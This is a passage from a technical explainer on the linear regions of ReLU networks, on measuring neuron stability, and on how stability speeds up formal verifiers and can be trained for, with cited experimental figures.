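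ExactLine, the exact method, also found a stretch that sampling had missed on one line of inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network. In that stretch, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back.

### Samples, slices and neighbourhoods

A second method records the activation pattern of each input in a dataset and counts the different patterns. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, use each input's on/off pattern as the label of its region. The method takes little compute and works for any number of inputs, but it gives only a lower bound on the number of regions. The count can't exceed the number of samples, and once nearly every sample has its own pattern, it is about the same for a network with a million regions as for one with a trillion.

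*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) finds every region on a two-dimensional slice, usually a polygon in the plane through three images. Each first-layer neuron whose boundary crosses the polygon cuts it along a straight line. The program computes where these lines meet each other and the polygon's edges, treats the crossings as a graph, and searches the graph for its smallest closed loops, which are the outlines of the regions. It then repeats this inside each region for the next layer.

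SplineCam finds the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice of a network's input space. For one layer of 1,000 neurons with about 8,000 inputs, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000. When the slice is a plane through three photographs, most of its points are blends that don't look like real photographs. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves extending the method efficiently to higher-dimensional slices to future research.

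Local complexity is the density of region boundaries near the data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) estimate it around a data point. They choose 25 random perpendicular directions and step a distance r, typically 0.005, forwards and backwards along each. They then pass the resulting 50 points through the network and count the neurons that are on for some points and off for others. All 50 points lie in the input box of radius r, so the count is a lower bound on the number of neurons that are unstable on that box.

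The method can miss a boundary that passes between the points, particularly in deep layers, where the earlier layers have distorted the neighbourhood. In a convolutional network, Humayun and colleagues found little distortion up to a radius of 0.014 and a rapid increase with depth for larger radii. The method also counts boundaries rather than regions. Ten boundaries that cross a neighbourhood make 11 regions if they don't meet inside it, but in 25 dimensions they can make as many as 1,024 if they intersect.

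Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity differently, in a form suited to proofs. They add random Gaussian noise to every bias, so that the boundaries shift slightly, and compute the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume around a point. Averaging this over the data gives the local complexity, which is approximately

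the sum over neurons of the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ × ρ(z(x)).

Here ‖∇z(x)‖ is how steeply the neuron's weighted input z changes with x, and ρ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at which the neuron switches. The sum leaves out neurons that can't affect the output at x. A neuron therefore contributes most when it is close to switching and its weighted input changes steeply with x.

Two networks that compute the same function can have different local complexities at the same point. For example, for the three-neuron function f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x + 3) and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density is about 4 boundaries per unit of length at the breakpoint x = 0.5 and almost zero at x = 1. If we double each neuron's weight and bias and halve its output weight, f and its breakpoints stay the same, but the density at x = 0.5 doubles to about 8. This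 happens because the same noise shifts the breakpoint only half as far.

### The expected number of regions

Boris Hanin and David Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights are random, as they are before training. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but reaching it requires very particular weights. For example, about 3n neurons can produce a zigzag with 2ⁿ teeth. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), they added a small amount of random noise to the weights and biases, and most of the teeth disappeared.

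The same paper proves that, for random weights, the average number of regions on a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons, however the neurons are arranged in layers. A neuron creates a breakpoint wherever its weighted input crosses the threshold set by its bias. To create many breakpoints, the input must cross that threshold repeatedly, which requires very steep slopes or a precisely placed bias. Both are rare with random weights, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of regions instead of multiplying the number already there.

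Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the result to any number of inputs. For N neurons and d inputs, with N at least d, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume in a sufficiently large cube is at most

(T × N)ᵈ / d!

where T is a constant that doesn't depend directly on the depth. The theorem has four assumptions:

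- The weights are random and have a continuous distribution.
- The biases also have a continuous distribution, even once the weights and the other biases are known.
- The average steepness of each neuron's weighted input is bounded over the whole input space.
- The biases do not cluster too tightly around particular values.

Neurons must also not share weights, which excludes convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result to hold for them.

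T depends on the bounds in the last two assumptions. These hold for wide networks with standard random initialisation, but they are not guaranteed to hold during training. The number of inputs affects the bound on regions even more, because it is the exponent. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by four with two inputs and by 1,024 with ten. If there are more inputs than neurons, the bound is 2ᴺ, which holds for any network. The theorem therefore adds nothing about the whole input space of a network with 192 neurons and 784-pixel images, but it makes useful predictions about lines and slices through that space.

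Hanin and Rolnick also argue informally that, over the whole input space, a deep network with random weights should have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons. We can check this estimate against Gaines and Bi's exact counts, which come from trained networks with four inputs. The middle column comes from the formula for a single layer.

| Neurons | Regions if all are in one layer | Average in trained networks with layers of eight |
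|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163 | 163 |
| 16 | 2,517 | 2,245 |
| 24 | 12,951 | 9,341 |
| 32 | 41,449 | 35,767 |

The deep networks have between 72% and 89% as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons would. Huchette and colleagues likewise note that shallow networks had slightly more regions in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. The gap is much larger when layers are very narrow. With five inputs and four layers of four neurons, Gaines and Bi found an average of 1,207 regions, while a single layer of 16 neurons would have 6,885.

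For deep networks too, an auditor can therefore often estimate the number of regions from the number of neurons and inputs alone. Any useful information about what the network learned has to come from where the regions are.

### What happens during training

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and counted regions on lines through the origin and a training image. At the start of training, the number of regions on a line was almost exactly the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value throughout. On planes through the origin and two training images, the number of regions started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed just as little.

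The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For a network with 192 neurons, that distance is between 0.002 and 0.008, so an input box with a radius larger than this will usually contain at least one boundary. Hanin and Rolnick also saw a slight shift towards larger regions, consistent with Novak and colleagues (2018).

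Hanin and Rolnick tested whether a harder task would force a network to create many more regions. They gave some of the MNIST images random labels, which a network can only memorise. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, where their formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number of regions rose with the amount to be memorised, but only by a small factor. When there was too much to memorise, training failed before the number could grow further.

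Much longer training has a larger effect. In one experiment, Humayun and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Local complexity around the data first fell, then rose while the network was fitting its training images, and fell again from about step 10,000. With batches of 200 images, that step comes after about 2,000 epochs, compared with 20 epochs in the earlier experiments.

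During the final fall, SplineCam slices showed region boundaries gathering near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In a similar network that started with larger weights, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions late in training, while two squares of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. The network had not become simpler everywhere, and a count over the whole input space could have failed to show the change.

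Humayun and colleagues link this migration to grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. In their runs with enlarged initial weights, test accuracy rose late. With standard initial weights, test accuracy levelled off early, but accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise around the time of the final fall in local complexity. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the migration causes the late improvement. The order of events fits this explanation, but some other change during long training could cause both the migration and the improvement. The paper also has no theory of why the migration happens so late.

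In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) recorded the activation patterns of a fixed set of validation inputs during training, along with the size of each weight update, for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and the ReLU layers of transformers. The patterns largely stopped changing about three times earlier than the weights did. They also proved that, for almost all weights and inputs, a sufficiently small change to the weights doesn't change an input's pattern.

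This can be consistent with the late migration, because an input keeps its pattern unless a boundary passes over it, even if nearby boundaries move farther away. The fully connected networks in the 2026 experiments also trained for at most 30 epochs, so those runs could not have shown what happens after 2,000. To know whether the regions have settled, an auditor would need to measure the distance from inputs to the boundaries as well as the patterns.

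### Architecture and training settings

Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to compare a fully connected network of 44,860 parameters with a convolutional network of 39,780. On the same slice of MNIST inputs, the fully connected network had 318 regions and the convolutional network had 8,814. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the counts were 1,364 and 28,222. The convolutional network applies each set of weights at many positions, so one set cuts the input space many times. Architecture can therefore affect the count much more than training did in Hanin and Rolnick's measurements, so comparing raw counts between architectures is misleading.

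Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as shifted or mirrored ones. A VGG11 classifier trained with augmentation had clearly more regions in the areas surrounding 90 test images than one trained without it. The difference was smaller for the larger VGG16. Humayun and colleagues interpret the higher density as a sign of better generalisation, which contradicts the idea that fewer regions near the data are better.

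Batch normalisation also raises the density of regions near data. This common technique rescales each neuron's weighted input using its average and spread over a batch of examples. An earlier proof shows that it places boundaries as close to the training data as possible. When Humayun and colleagues added it to their convolutional networks, local complexity rose and the late gain in robustness disappeared or came much later. In a larger classifier trained with batch normalisation on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, local complexity kept rising and there was no sign of migration.

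The evidence on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is mixed. Patel and Montúfar derive an upper bound on local complexity that shrinks as the penalty grows, but only under assumptions about the late phase of training. In their experiments with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, stronger weight decay made the late drop in local complexity start earlier and end at a lower value. Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay could hasten or delay the migration, and that strong weight decay could lower the peak in local complexity and remove the late drop that follows it. Final local complexity may therefore be low because boundaries moved away from the data late in training or because they never accumulated near it.

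In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, other settings mainly affected when the migration happened. Wider and deeper networks, larger batches and more training data made it happen earlier, while more randomly labelled data delayed it. Zhang and Wu (2020) examined how dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, affects the regions. Some training methods directly target the regions or neuron stability.

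### What a low count near the data means

A low region count means that the network is close to affine around the data, and it may also reflect simpler internal representations. Patel and Montúfar compared local complexity with the number of independent directions in which a layer's features vary when the input changes slightly. On an artificial task with 100 inputs, the two fell together late in training, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the layer. The relationship was less clear on MNIST.

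The link to robustness is weaker, because a function can be both affine and steep. The function 100x has no region boundaries, but lowering x from 0.01 to −0.01 changes its value from 1 to −1. Patel and Montúfar prove that low local complexity limits the network's average steepness near the data, but the limit also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify changes. If that amplification grows during training, the network can become steeper even as its boundaries move away. Their direct guarantee that no adversarial examples exist near a data point covers only networks with a single input.

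Their experiments show the same gap. In a network whose initial weights were twice the usual size, local complexity and average steepness both fell late in training, and accuracy on adversarial examples rose. With initial weights of the usual size, local complexity still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but average steepness sometimes increased, so low steepness can't fully explain the better accuracy.

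Adversarial accuracy is also an imperfect measure of robustness, because an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. The usual attacks follow the network's gradient, and Patel and Montúfar point out that small gradients make these attacks less effective. Humayun and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and robustness rose under it too. This makes it less likely that the gain is only an artefact of one attack, but it does not prove robustness.

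The results for augmentation and batch normalisation suggest that the training recipe can change the number of regions without a matching change in quality. A low count near the data is therefore best read as a sign that the function is locally simple. It is weak evidence of robustness, mainly in comparisons between stages of the same training run or between networks with the same architecture and recipe.

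Different estimates of the number of regions agree better on trends than on levels. Humayun and colleagues compared their neuron count with SplineCam's exact region count around 500 training images at 20 points during training, and both fell, rose and fell again. Hanin and Rolnick's counts for networks with N neurons are also consistent with each other, at about N regions along a line and N²/2 on a plane. But these numbers have different units, and none can be converted into the number of regions in the full input space. The trend can also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. In the shallowest network Humayun and colleagues tested, the final fall in local complexity appeared in large neighbourhoods but not in small ones, possibly because some boundaries very close to the training images had not moved.

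## How is neuron stability measured, and why does it save a verifier work?

Sampling can show that a neuron is unstable on an input box by finding one point where it is on and another where it is off, but it can't prove that the neuron is stable. To prove stability, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the neuron's pre-activation over the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron never switches off, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with the identity function. If u ≤ 0, the neuron never switches on, and the verifier replaces its output with zero. If l < 0 < u, the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable.

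### Interval bounds

The simplest method works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron has bias b and weights wⱼ, and its jth input lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The pre-activation is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its maximum and every input with a negative weight is at its minimum:

u = b + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over negative weights)

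l = b + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over negative weights)

Applying ReLU to both numbers gives the range of the neuron's output, which the next layer takes as its input range.

Duong and colleagues illustrate their verifier, VeriStable, on a small network with two inputs, x₀ between −2 and 2 and x₁ between −1 and 1. One neuron has the pre-activation 0.4x₀ − 0.5x₁ − 0.8. Its upper bound is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.5 and its lower bound is −0.8 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −2.1, so it is unstable.

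These bounds are exact in the first layer, because each input can reach either end of its range whatever the others do. In later layers they can be too wide. Xiao and colleagues give an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are x + 2 and −x + 2. The first neuron lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so the interval formulas put their sum, which is the output, between 3 and 5. But an output of 3 would require x to be 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. Both lower bounds are positive, so both neurons are always on and pass on their pre-activations unchanged. The output is therefore (x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4 for every x.

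Xiao and colleagues use this cancellation in an improved interval method, which substitutes a neuron's formula instead of its range wherever the neuron is certain to be on. This takes more memory and computation, since the number of matrix multiplications grows with the square of the number of layers. Stable neurons help before any search begins, because identifying one can tighten the bounds in later layers and so reveal more stable neurons.

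### Linear bounds

An unstable neuron has no single formula to substitute, but two straight lines can enclose it. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use the standard pair for a pre-activation z between l and u:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the values of ReLU at the two ends of the range. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, and some verifiers search for the slope that gives the best result. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier works backwards from the output to the inputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line where the ReLU has a positive weight and with its upper line where the weight is negative. The result is an affine function of the inputs, c + a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d, and its minimum over a box of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

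This method gave the lower bound of 4.1 for the three-neuron network on the box around 0.5. Neuron B's pre-activation there lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the upper line that limits its output is (x − 0.3)/2.

The gap between the upper line and ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u + |l|). For a neuron whose pre-activation runs from −2 to 2, the gap is 1. For one that runs from −0.01 to 5, it is about 0.01. Each counts as one unstable neuron, although the second barely loosens the bounds.

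### The measured share depends on the method

Xiao and colleagues used three methods to count the unstable neurons in their image classifiers. The table gives the average counts for the third layer of two MNIST networks, with boxes of radius 0.1. Xiao and colleagues trained the second network to have more stable neurons. The verifier's own bounds come from linear programs.

| Bounding method | Ordinary network | Network trained for stability |
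|---|---|---|
| Verifier's linear programs | 31.73 | 14.67 |
| Improved intervals | 43.40 (+36.8%) | 18.97 (+29.4%) |
| Plain intervals | 69.96 (+120.5%) | 33.51 (+128.5%) |

The layer has 100 neurons, including any that pruning had already fixed in one state, so 68%, 57% or 30% of the ordinary network's neurons in that layer are stable, depending on the method. Measuring two networks with different methods can reverse the comparison between them. Plain intervals find 33.51 unstable neurons in the network trained for stability, more than the linear programs find in the ordinary one.

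The difference between the methods' counts varies, so no fixed correction converts one into another. In the first layer, all three methods give the same count. In the third layer of an ordinary network that Xiao and colleagues trained for boxes of radius 0.3, plain intervals overestimate the number of unstable neurons by only 18.5%. An auditor who reports the share of stable neurons therefore has to name the bounding method, the network and the box.

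Any neuron that a sound method labels stable is stable, so the measured stable share can be too low but not too high. Even the counts in the first row may overstate the number of unstable neurons, because a linear program has to relax the unstable neurons in earlier layers. Sampling can only err by missing unstable neurons, so it never underestimates the stable share. The true share therefore lies between the two measurements.

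Better bounds also take longer to compute. In the ordinary network, the verifier spent an average of 9.61 seconds per image computing bounds and setting up the problem, and 6.43 seconds solving it. Interval bounds, which are faster to compute, would have shortened the first step but left more neurons for the second step to handle.

### Branch and bound, step by step

If the first bound on the output does not prove the property, a complete verifier divides the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines each subproblem as a set of inputs together with a list of neurons whose states the verifier has fixed. The search begins with the whole box and an empty list, and repeats four steps:

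1. Bound the pre-activation of every neuron, given the states fixed so far.
2. Replace each neuron that is still unstable with its relaxation, and bound the output.
3. If the bound proves the property, close this subproblem. If a counterexample turns up, stop the whole search.
4. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Return to step 1 for each.

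Splitting a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case removes its relaxation error. Each case also covers only the inputs that put the neuron in that state, which can tighten the bounds of other neurons.

In Duong and colleagues' example, the network has four hidden neurons, and the property to prove is that the output y₀ always exceeds y₁. At first all four neurons appear unstable, and the lower bound on y₀ − y₁ is −0.166, which is too low to prove the property. Linear programs then raise one neuron's lower bound from −0.16 to 0, which shows that the neuron is stable and improves the output bound to −0.094. Next, VeriStable splits a neuron whose pre-activation ranges from −0.6 to 1.2 into off and on cases. With the neuron off, the output bound is 0.0001, so the property holds. With it on, the bound is still −0.094, so VeriStable splits the neuron whose pre-activation is 0.4x₀ − 0.5x₁ −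 0.8. After a few more rounds, it has proved the property in every case.

Four unstable neurons would allow 16 activation patterns. Finding one of them stable leaves eight, and the single bound of 0.0001 rules out four of those eight.

Most of the engineering in a verifier goes into saving more work in this way. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers tighten their bounds again after each split to slow the growth of the search tree. The new bounds can force other neurons into one state or show that no input produces the chosen combination of states. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how both results remove branches from the tree.

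Verifiers based on mixed-integer programming work in much the same way. The verifier that Xiao and colleagues used has on/off variables only for the unstable neurons, and the solver branches on these variables. For networks with few inputs, many verifiers instead divide the input box into smaller boxes, on which more neurons are stable.

### A ceiling of 2ᵁ

Once the search has fixed each of the U unstable neurons as on or off, a linear program can settle the query, so branch and bound on neurons needs at most 2ᵁ cases. Zhou and colleagues add that any exact verifier that separates the on and off states may need on the order of 2ᵁ subproblems in the worst case. Each additional stable neuron halves the maximum, so ten more divide it by 1,024.

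The ceiling is a poor guide to how long a typical query takes. Xiao and colleagues' ordinary network had 278 unstable neurons per image on average. For an image with that many, the ceiling is about 5 × 10⁸³ cases, too many for any computer to examine. Yet the verifier settled about 97% of the images within 120 seconds each, because it closed most branches long before it had fixed every neuron.

Errors in the bounding method also raise the ceiling. For the third layer of that network, plain intervals give about 38 more unstable neurons than the linear programs do, which multiplies the ceiling by about 275 billion for the same network and box. Xiao and colleagues also found that some queries took a long time despite having few unstable neurons. A ceiling of 2³⁰ is still about a billion cases, and the verifier may have to check many of them if the bounds are loose and the property holds by only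 a narrow margin.

### From unstable neurons to linear regions

The upper bound on cases also applies to regions, since a box with U unstable neurons contains at most 2ᵁ activation regions. This is a local version of the 2ᴺ bound in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014).

With few inputs, geometry lowers the limit considerably. In a single layer, each unstable neuron cuts the box along one hyperplane. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that m hyperplanes in d dimensions create a number of pieces that grows no faster than mᵈ. For 100 unstable neurons and two inputs, the exact maximum is

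1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions,

while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. There is also a minimum. If no two of the boundaries coincide, each one divides at least one existing region, so there are at least 101 regions. Knowing the number of unstable neurons in this layer thus fixes the region count only to within a factor of about 50.

*Hyperlyve* gives an example where the number of regions is below the maximum. The network has two inputs and one layer of eight neurons. There are 256 conceivable patterns and the formula allows up to 37 regions, but the program found 16. This kind of network is meant to prove that a controlled system settles at the origin, and its boundaries naturally meet there. Eight lines through one point divide the plane into 16 parts.

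In deeper networks, the same reasoning applies within each region of the earlier layers. A neuron that is stable on a region has the whole region on one side of its boundary, so only unstable neurons can divide the region further. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) uses this to tighten the upper bound on the number of regions in trained networks. We can combine this with a 2017 bound, cited by Serra and colleagues, that multiplies the layers' separate limits. If a network has two inputs and 50 unstable neurons in each of two layers, a box can contain at most 1,276² regions, or about 1.6 million.

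These savings disappear once there are at least as many inputs as unstable neurons. The geometric limit therefore helps with a controller that reads a few sensors, but not with a 784-pixel image on which 278 neurons are unstable.

### Neurons that become stable during the search

The number of unstable neurons falls as the search proceeds, often by more than one per split. Take a box in which x and y both run from −1 to 1, and two neurons with these pre-activations:

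- P: x + y − 1, which runs from −3 to 1
- Q: x + y − 0.5, which runs from −2.5 to 1.5

Both neurons are unstable on the box. But if P is on, x + y is at least 1, so Q's pre-activation is at least 0.5 and Q is on too. Q is therefore stable in that branch, and the verifier doesn't need to split it. If P is off, Q can still be on or off, so only three of the four patterns occur.

VeriStable looks for more stable neurons during its search. After fixing the states of some neurons, it formulates the remaining problem as a mixed-integer program and uses an optimisation solver to tighten the bounds on up to 64 others at a time. It prioritises neurons with a bound close to zero, since a small improvement may be enough to make them stable. If the solver can't finish, VeriStable keeps the old bounds. Most of the gains come early in the search, when each stable neuron removes the largest part of the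 tree.

Duong and colleagues measured the effect on 51 hard MNIST problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. They added stabilisation, parallel processing of many branches, and restarts to an earlier verifier, NeuralSAT. Restarts abandon a poor order of splits but keep the information gained from the search.

| Features added to NeuralSAT | Problems solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
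| None | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel processing | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel processing and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel processing and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Stability alone accounts for only part of the twelvefold improvement, since it raised the number of solved problems only from four to six. Stabilisation helped much more once the program could process branches in parallel, because the program can cover a larger part of a narrower tree at each step.

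VeriStable solved 48 of these problems, and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, solved 40. This comparison needs more caution because Duong and colleagues built the benchmark by discarding every problem that α,β-CROWN or a second verifier could solve within 200 seconds. On the paper's four other groups of benchmarks, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties.

### Clipping the box

Tightening every hidden neuron's bounds after every split would find more stable neurons, but it is slow. Zhou and colleagues put the time for a full recomputation at about 10 seconds per subproblem in a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Many verifiers therefore compute these bounds once at the start and keep them.

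Clip-and-Verify updates the neuron bounds with less computation. It reuses the initial computation's linear bounds, which bound each neuron in terms of the inputs. If a split fixes a neuron as on, the verifier can discard any input for which the neuron's upper linear bound is negative, because the neuron can't be on there. If the split fixes the neuron as off, the verifier can discard any input for which the lower bound is positive. When the search divides the inputs instead, the verifier can use the linear bound on the output to find and discard the part of the box where the property is already proved.

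Relaxed clipping, one of the method's two versions, shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the remaining inputs, then evaluates the stored linear bounds on it. In the example above, fixing P as on requires x + y ≥ 1. Since neither x nor y can exceed 1, each must be at least 0, so both now run from 0 to 1. On this smaller box, Q's pre-activation runs from −0.5 to 1.5, which is a tighter range, but Q still looks unstable.

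Complete clipping applies the condition x + y ≥ 1 to Q and finds a lower bound of 0.5, which proves that Q is stable. With a single condition, each calculation only requires maximising a piecewise linear function of one variable, which a graphics processor can do for many neurons at once. With several conditions, the program handles them one at a time. In one test, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a standard linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

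On benchmarks where the verifier splits neurons, clipping helped it prove more properties within the time limit. Adding clipping to BICCOS, the stronger of two existing methods, raised the number proved from 121 to 131 on one set of image classification problems, where at most 168 were provable. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the number rose from 138 to 144 out of at most 157. It rose by two on another benchmark and by one on a fourth.

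The largest reductions came on benchmarks where the verifier divides the input box. The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without complete clipping.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without | Subproblems with | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 84 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 169 |
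| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 2,846 |

On the control systems, clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%. On the computer systems, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer, because each subproblem took longer to process. Relaxed clipping was faster than α,β-CROWN alone on all three. The number of subproblems is a poor substitute for running time when verifiers take different amounts of time per subproblem.

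Complete clipping helped most on the hardest queries. For one quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days, relaxed clipping needed about 58 hours, and complete clipping needed about 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems. For a version of the task with a larger set of states, only complete clipping finished.

### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of splits affects how quickly other neurons become stable. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that tries out several splits before choosing one. At the top of the search tree, where a bad choice adds the most work, the verifier selects 10 or 15 candidate neurons, simulates splitting each one and then a second neuron after it, and scores the results. Further down, it returns to a faster rule.

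Marabou, one of the two modified verifiers, scores a split by how many other neurons it makes stable. If a split fixes a neurons in one branch and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). Fixing nine and one scores 0.8, while fixing five and five scores 2.3. The score favors balance because a balanced split lowers the maximum number of cases left to check. Each split also fixes the neuron being split, so with 20 unstable neurons, the nine-and-one split leaves 10 in one branch and 18 in the other, or at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁸ = 263,168 cases. The five-and-five split leaves 14 in each, or at most 32,768 cases.

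Trial splits can also settle a neuron's state. If a neuron is on in both branches of a trial split, it is on for every input in the current subproblem, whichever neuron the verifier then chooses to split. Davis and colleagues use this shortcut in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where it is unsound because bounds can loosen when the bounds on earlier neurons tighten.

On 235 problems defined by activation patterns, lookahead raised the number that Marabou solved from 30 to 47 with one splitting rule and from 19 to 24 with another. The first gain depends on the settings, since other configurations solved as few as 36. On the larger MNIST networks, the number of solved problems barely changed and sometimes fell slightly. In α,β-CROWN, which already tried out single splits, lookahead gave an average speedup of 15% to 24% on problems that required branching, but the verifier solved only two more.

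The trials save time only when the search is long. On one easy problem, lookahead increased Marabou's time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard one, it cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds. Turning off the permanent fixing of neurons left the count of 47 solved problems unchanged and added about 33 seconds per solved problem on another benchmark. Most of the extra problems solved therefore came from choosing better splits.

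## How can a network be trained for stability, and what does it cost?

Training can make most of a network's unstable neurons stable. This usually lowers test accuracy by about one percentage point or less on MNIST, but often by several points on CIFAR-10, and sometimes by more than ten. Some methods add a penalty for instability to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Others shift, remove or replace individual neurons, or train the network so that simple bounds are enough to prove its predictions robust.

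### A penalty on each neuron's bounds

Xiao and colleagues introduced the ReLU Stability loss, or RS loss. For each training image, the program computes interval bounds l and u on every neuron's pre-activation over the surrounding input box. It then adds the term

−tanh(1 + u × l)

for each neuron, multiplied by a weight that sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. If the neuron is stable, u and l have the same sign, so their product is positive and the term is close to its minimum of −1. If the neuron is unstable, the product is negative and the term can rise towards +1.

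The penalty uses a smooth tanh term instead of the number of unstable neurons because that number changes in jumps, which gives training no direction in which to adjust the weights. For the three-neuron network and the box of radius 0.2 around x = 0.5, neuron B's pre-activation runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so its term is −tanh(0.96), or about −0.74. Neuron C is always on, and its term is almost exactly −1. A neuron whose pre-activation ran from −2 to 2 would have a term of almost +1.

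Because interval bounds label some stable neurons unstable, the loss penalises those neurons too, which restricts the network for no benefit.

On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, a network trained with a strong penalty had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without it, and the verifier was 65 times faster. Test accuracy fell by 1.00 percentage point. The next table shows results for the penalty weights that Xiao and colleagues chose for their main comparison. The number before each arrow is the result without RS loss, and the number after it is the result with RS loss. All the networks had adversarial training, meaning they learned from adversarial examples generated during training. They also had sparse weights, which speed up verification on their own.

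| Dataset and radius | Unstable neurons | Test accuracy (%) | Verified share (%) | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 6.43 → 0.49 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 9.41 → 1.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 11.80 → 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 21.75 → 13.50 |
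| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 82.91 → 22.33 |

On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, the verified share nearly tripled, but the network misclassified about a tenth more of the unaltered test images.

That last row also shows the difference between a robust network and one that is easy to check. Without RS loss, the network was provably robust on 7.09% of the test images, and an attack left 31.28% of its predictions correct and unchanged. The true share of robust images was somewhere between these figures, because the verifier ran out of time on most of the remaining images. With RS loss, the verifier proved robustness for 20.27% and found counterexamples for all but 22.74%. The range of uncertainty shrank from about 24 percentage points to 2.5. The examiner learns far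 more about the second network, but can't tell from these figures which network is more robust.

The penalty does little to stabilize neurons that are far from stable, because the tanh function is almost flat when its input is far below zero. The slope is about 0.45 for neuron B but only 0.01 for a neuron that ranges from −2 to 2. For one that ranges from −5 to 5, the slope is less than 10⁻²⁰, so the penalty has no practical effect.

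Tsay (2026), *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, instead penalizes each unstable neuron by its distance to stability, which is the smaller of −l and u. Stable neurons have zero penalty. Neuron B's penalty is 0.2, and the neuron that runs from −2 to 2 has a penalty of 2. Training pushes the nearer bound toward zero with the same force at any distance.

Tsay also tested a penalty on the width u − l, which tightens the relaxation of neurons that stay unstable, and a penalty on the gap between the relaxed output and the true one. These penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with training without a penalty, and accuracy stayed competitive. The speedup may not carry over to classifiers, because Tsay's networks approximate numerical functions so that an optimisation solver can search for the best input. That search must find the exact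 optimum, whereas a robustness query is settled as soon as the lower bound on the margin is above zero.

### Training neurons to behave consistently

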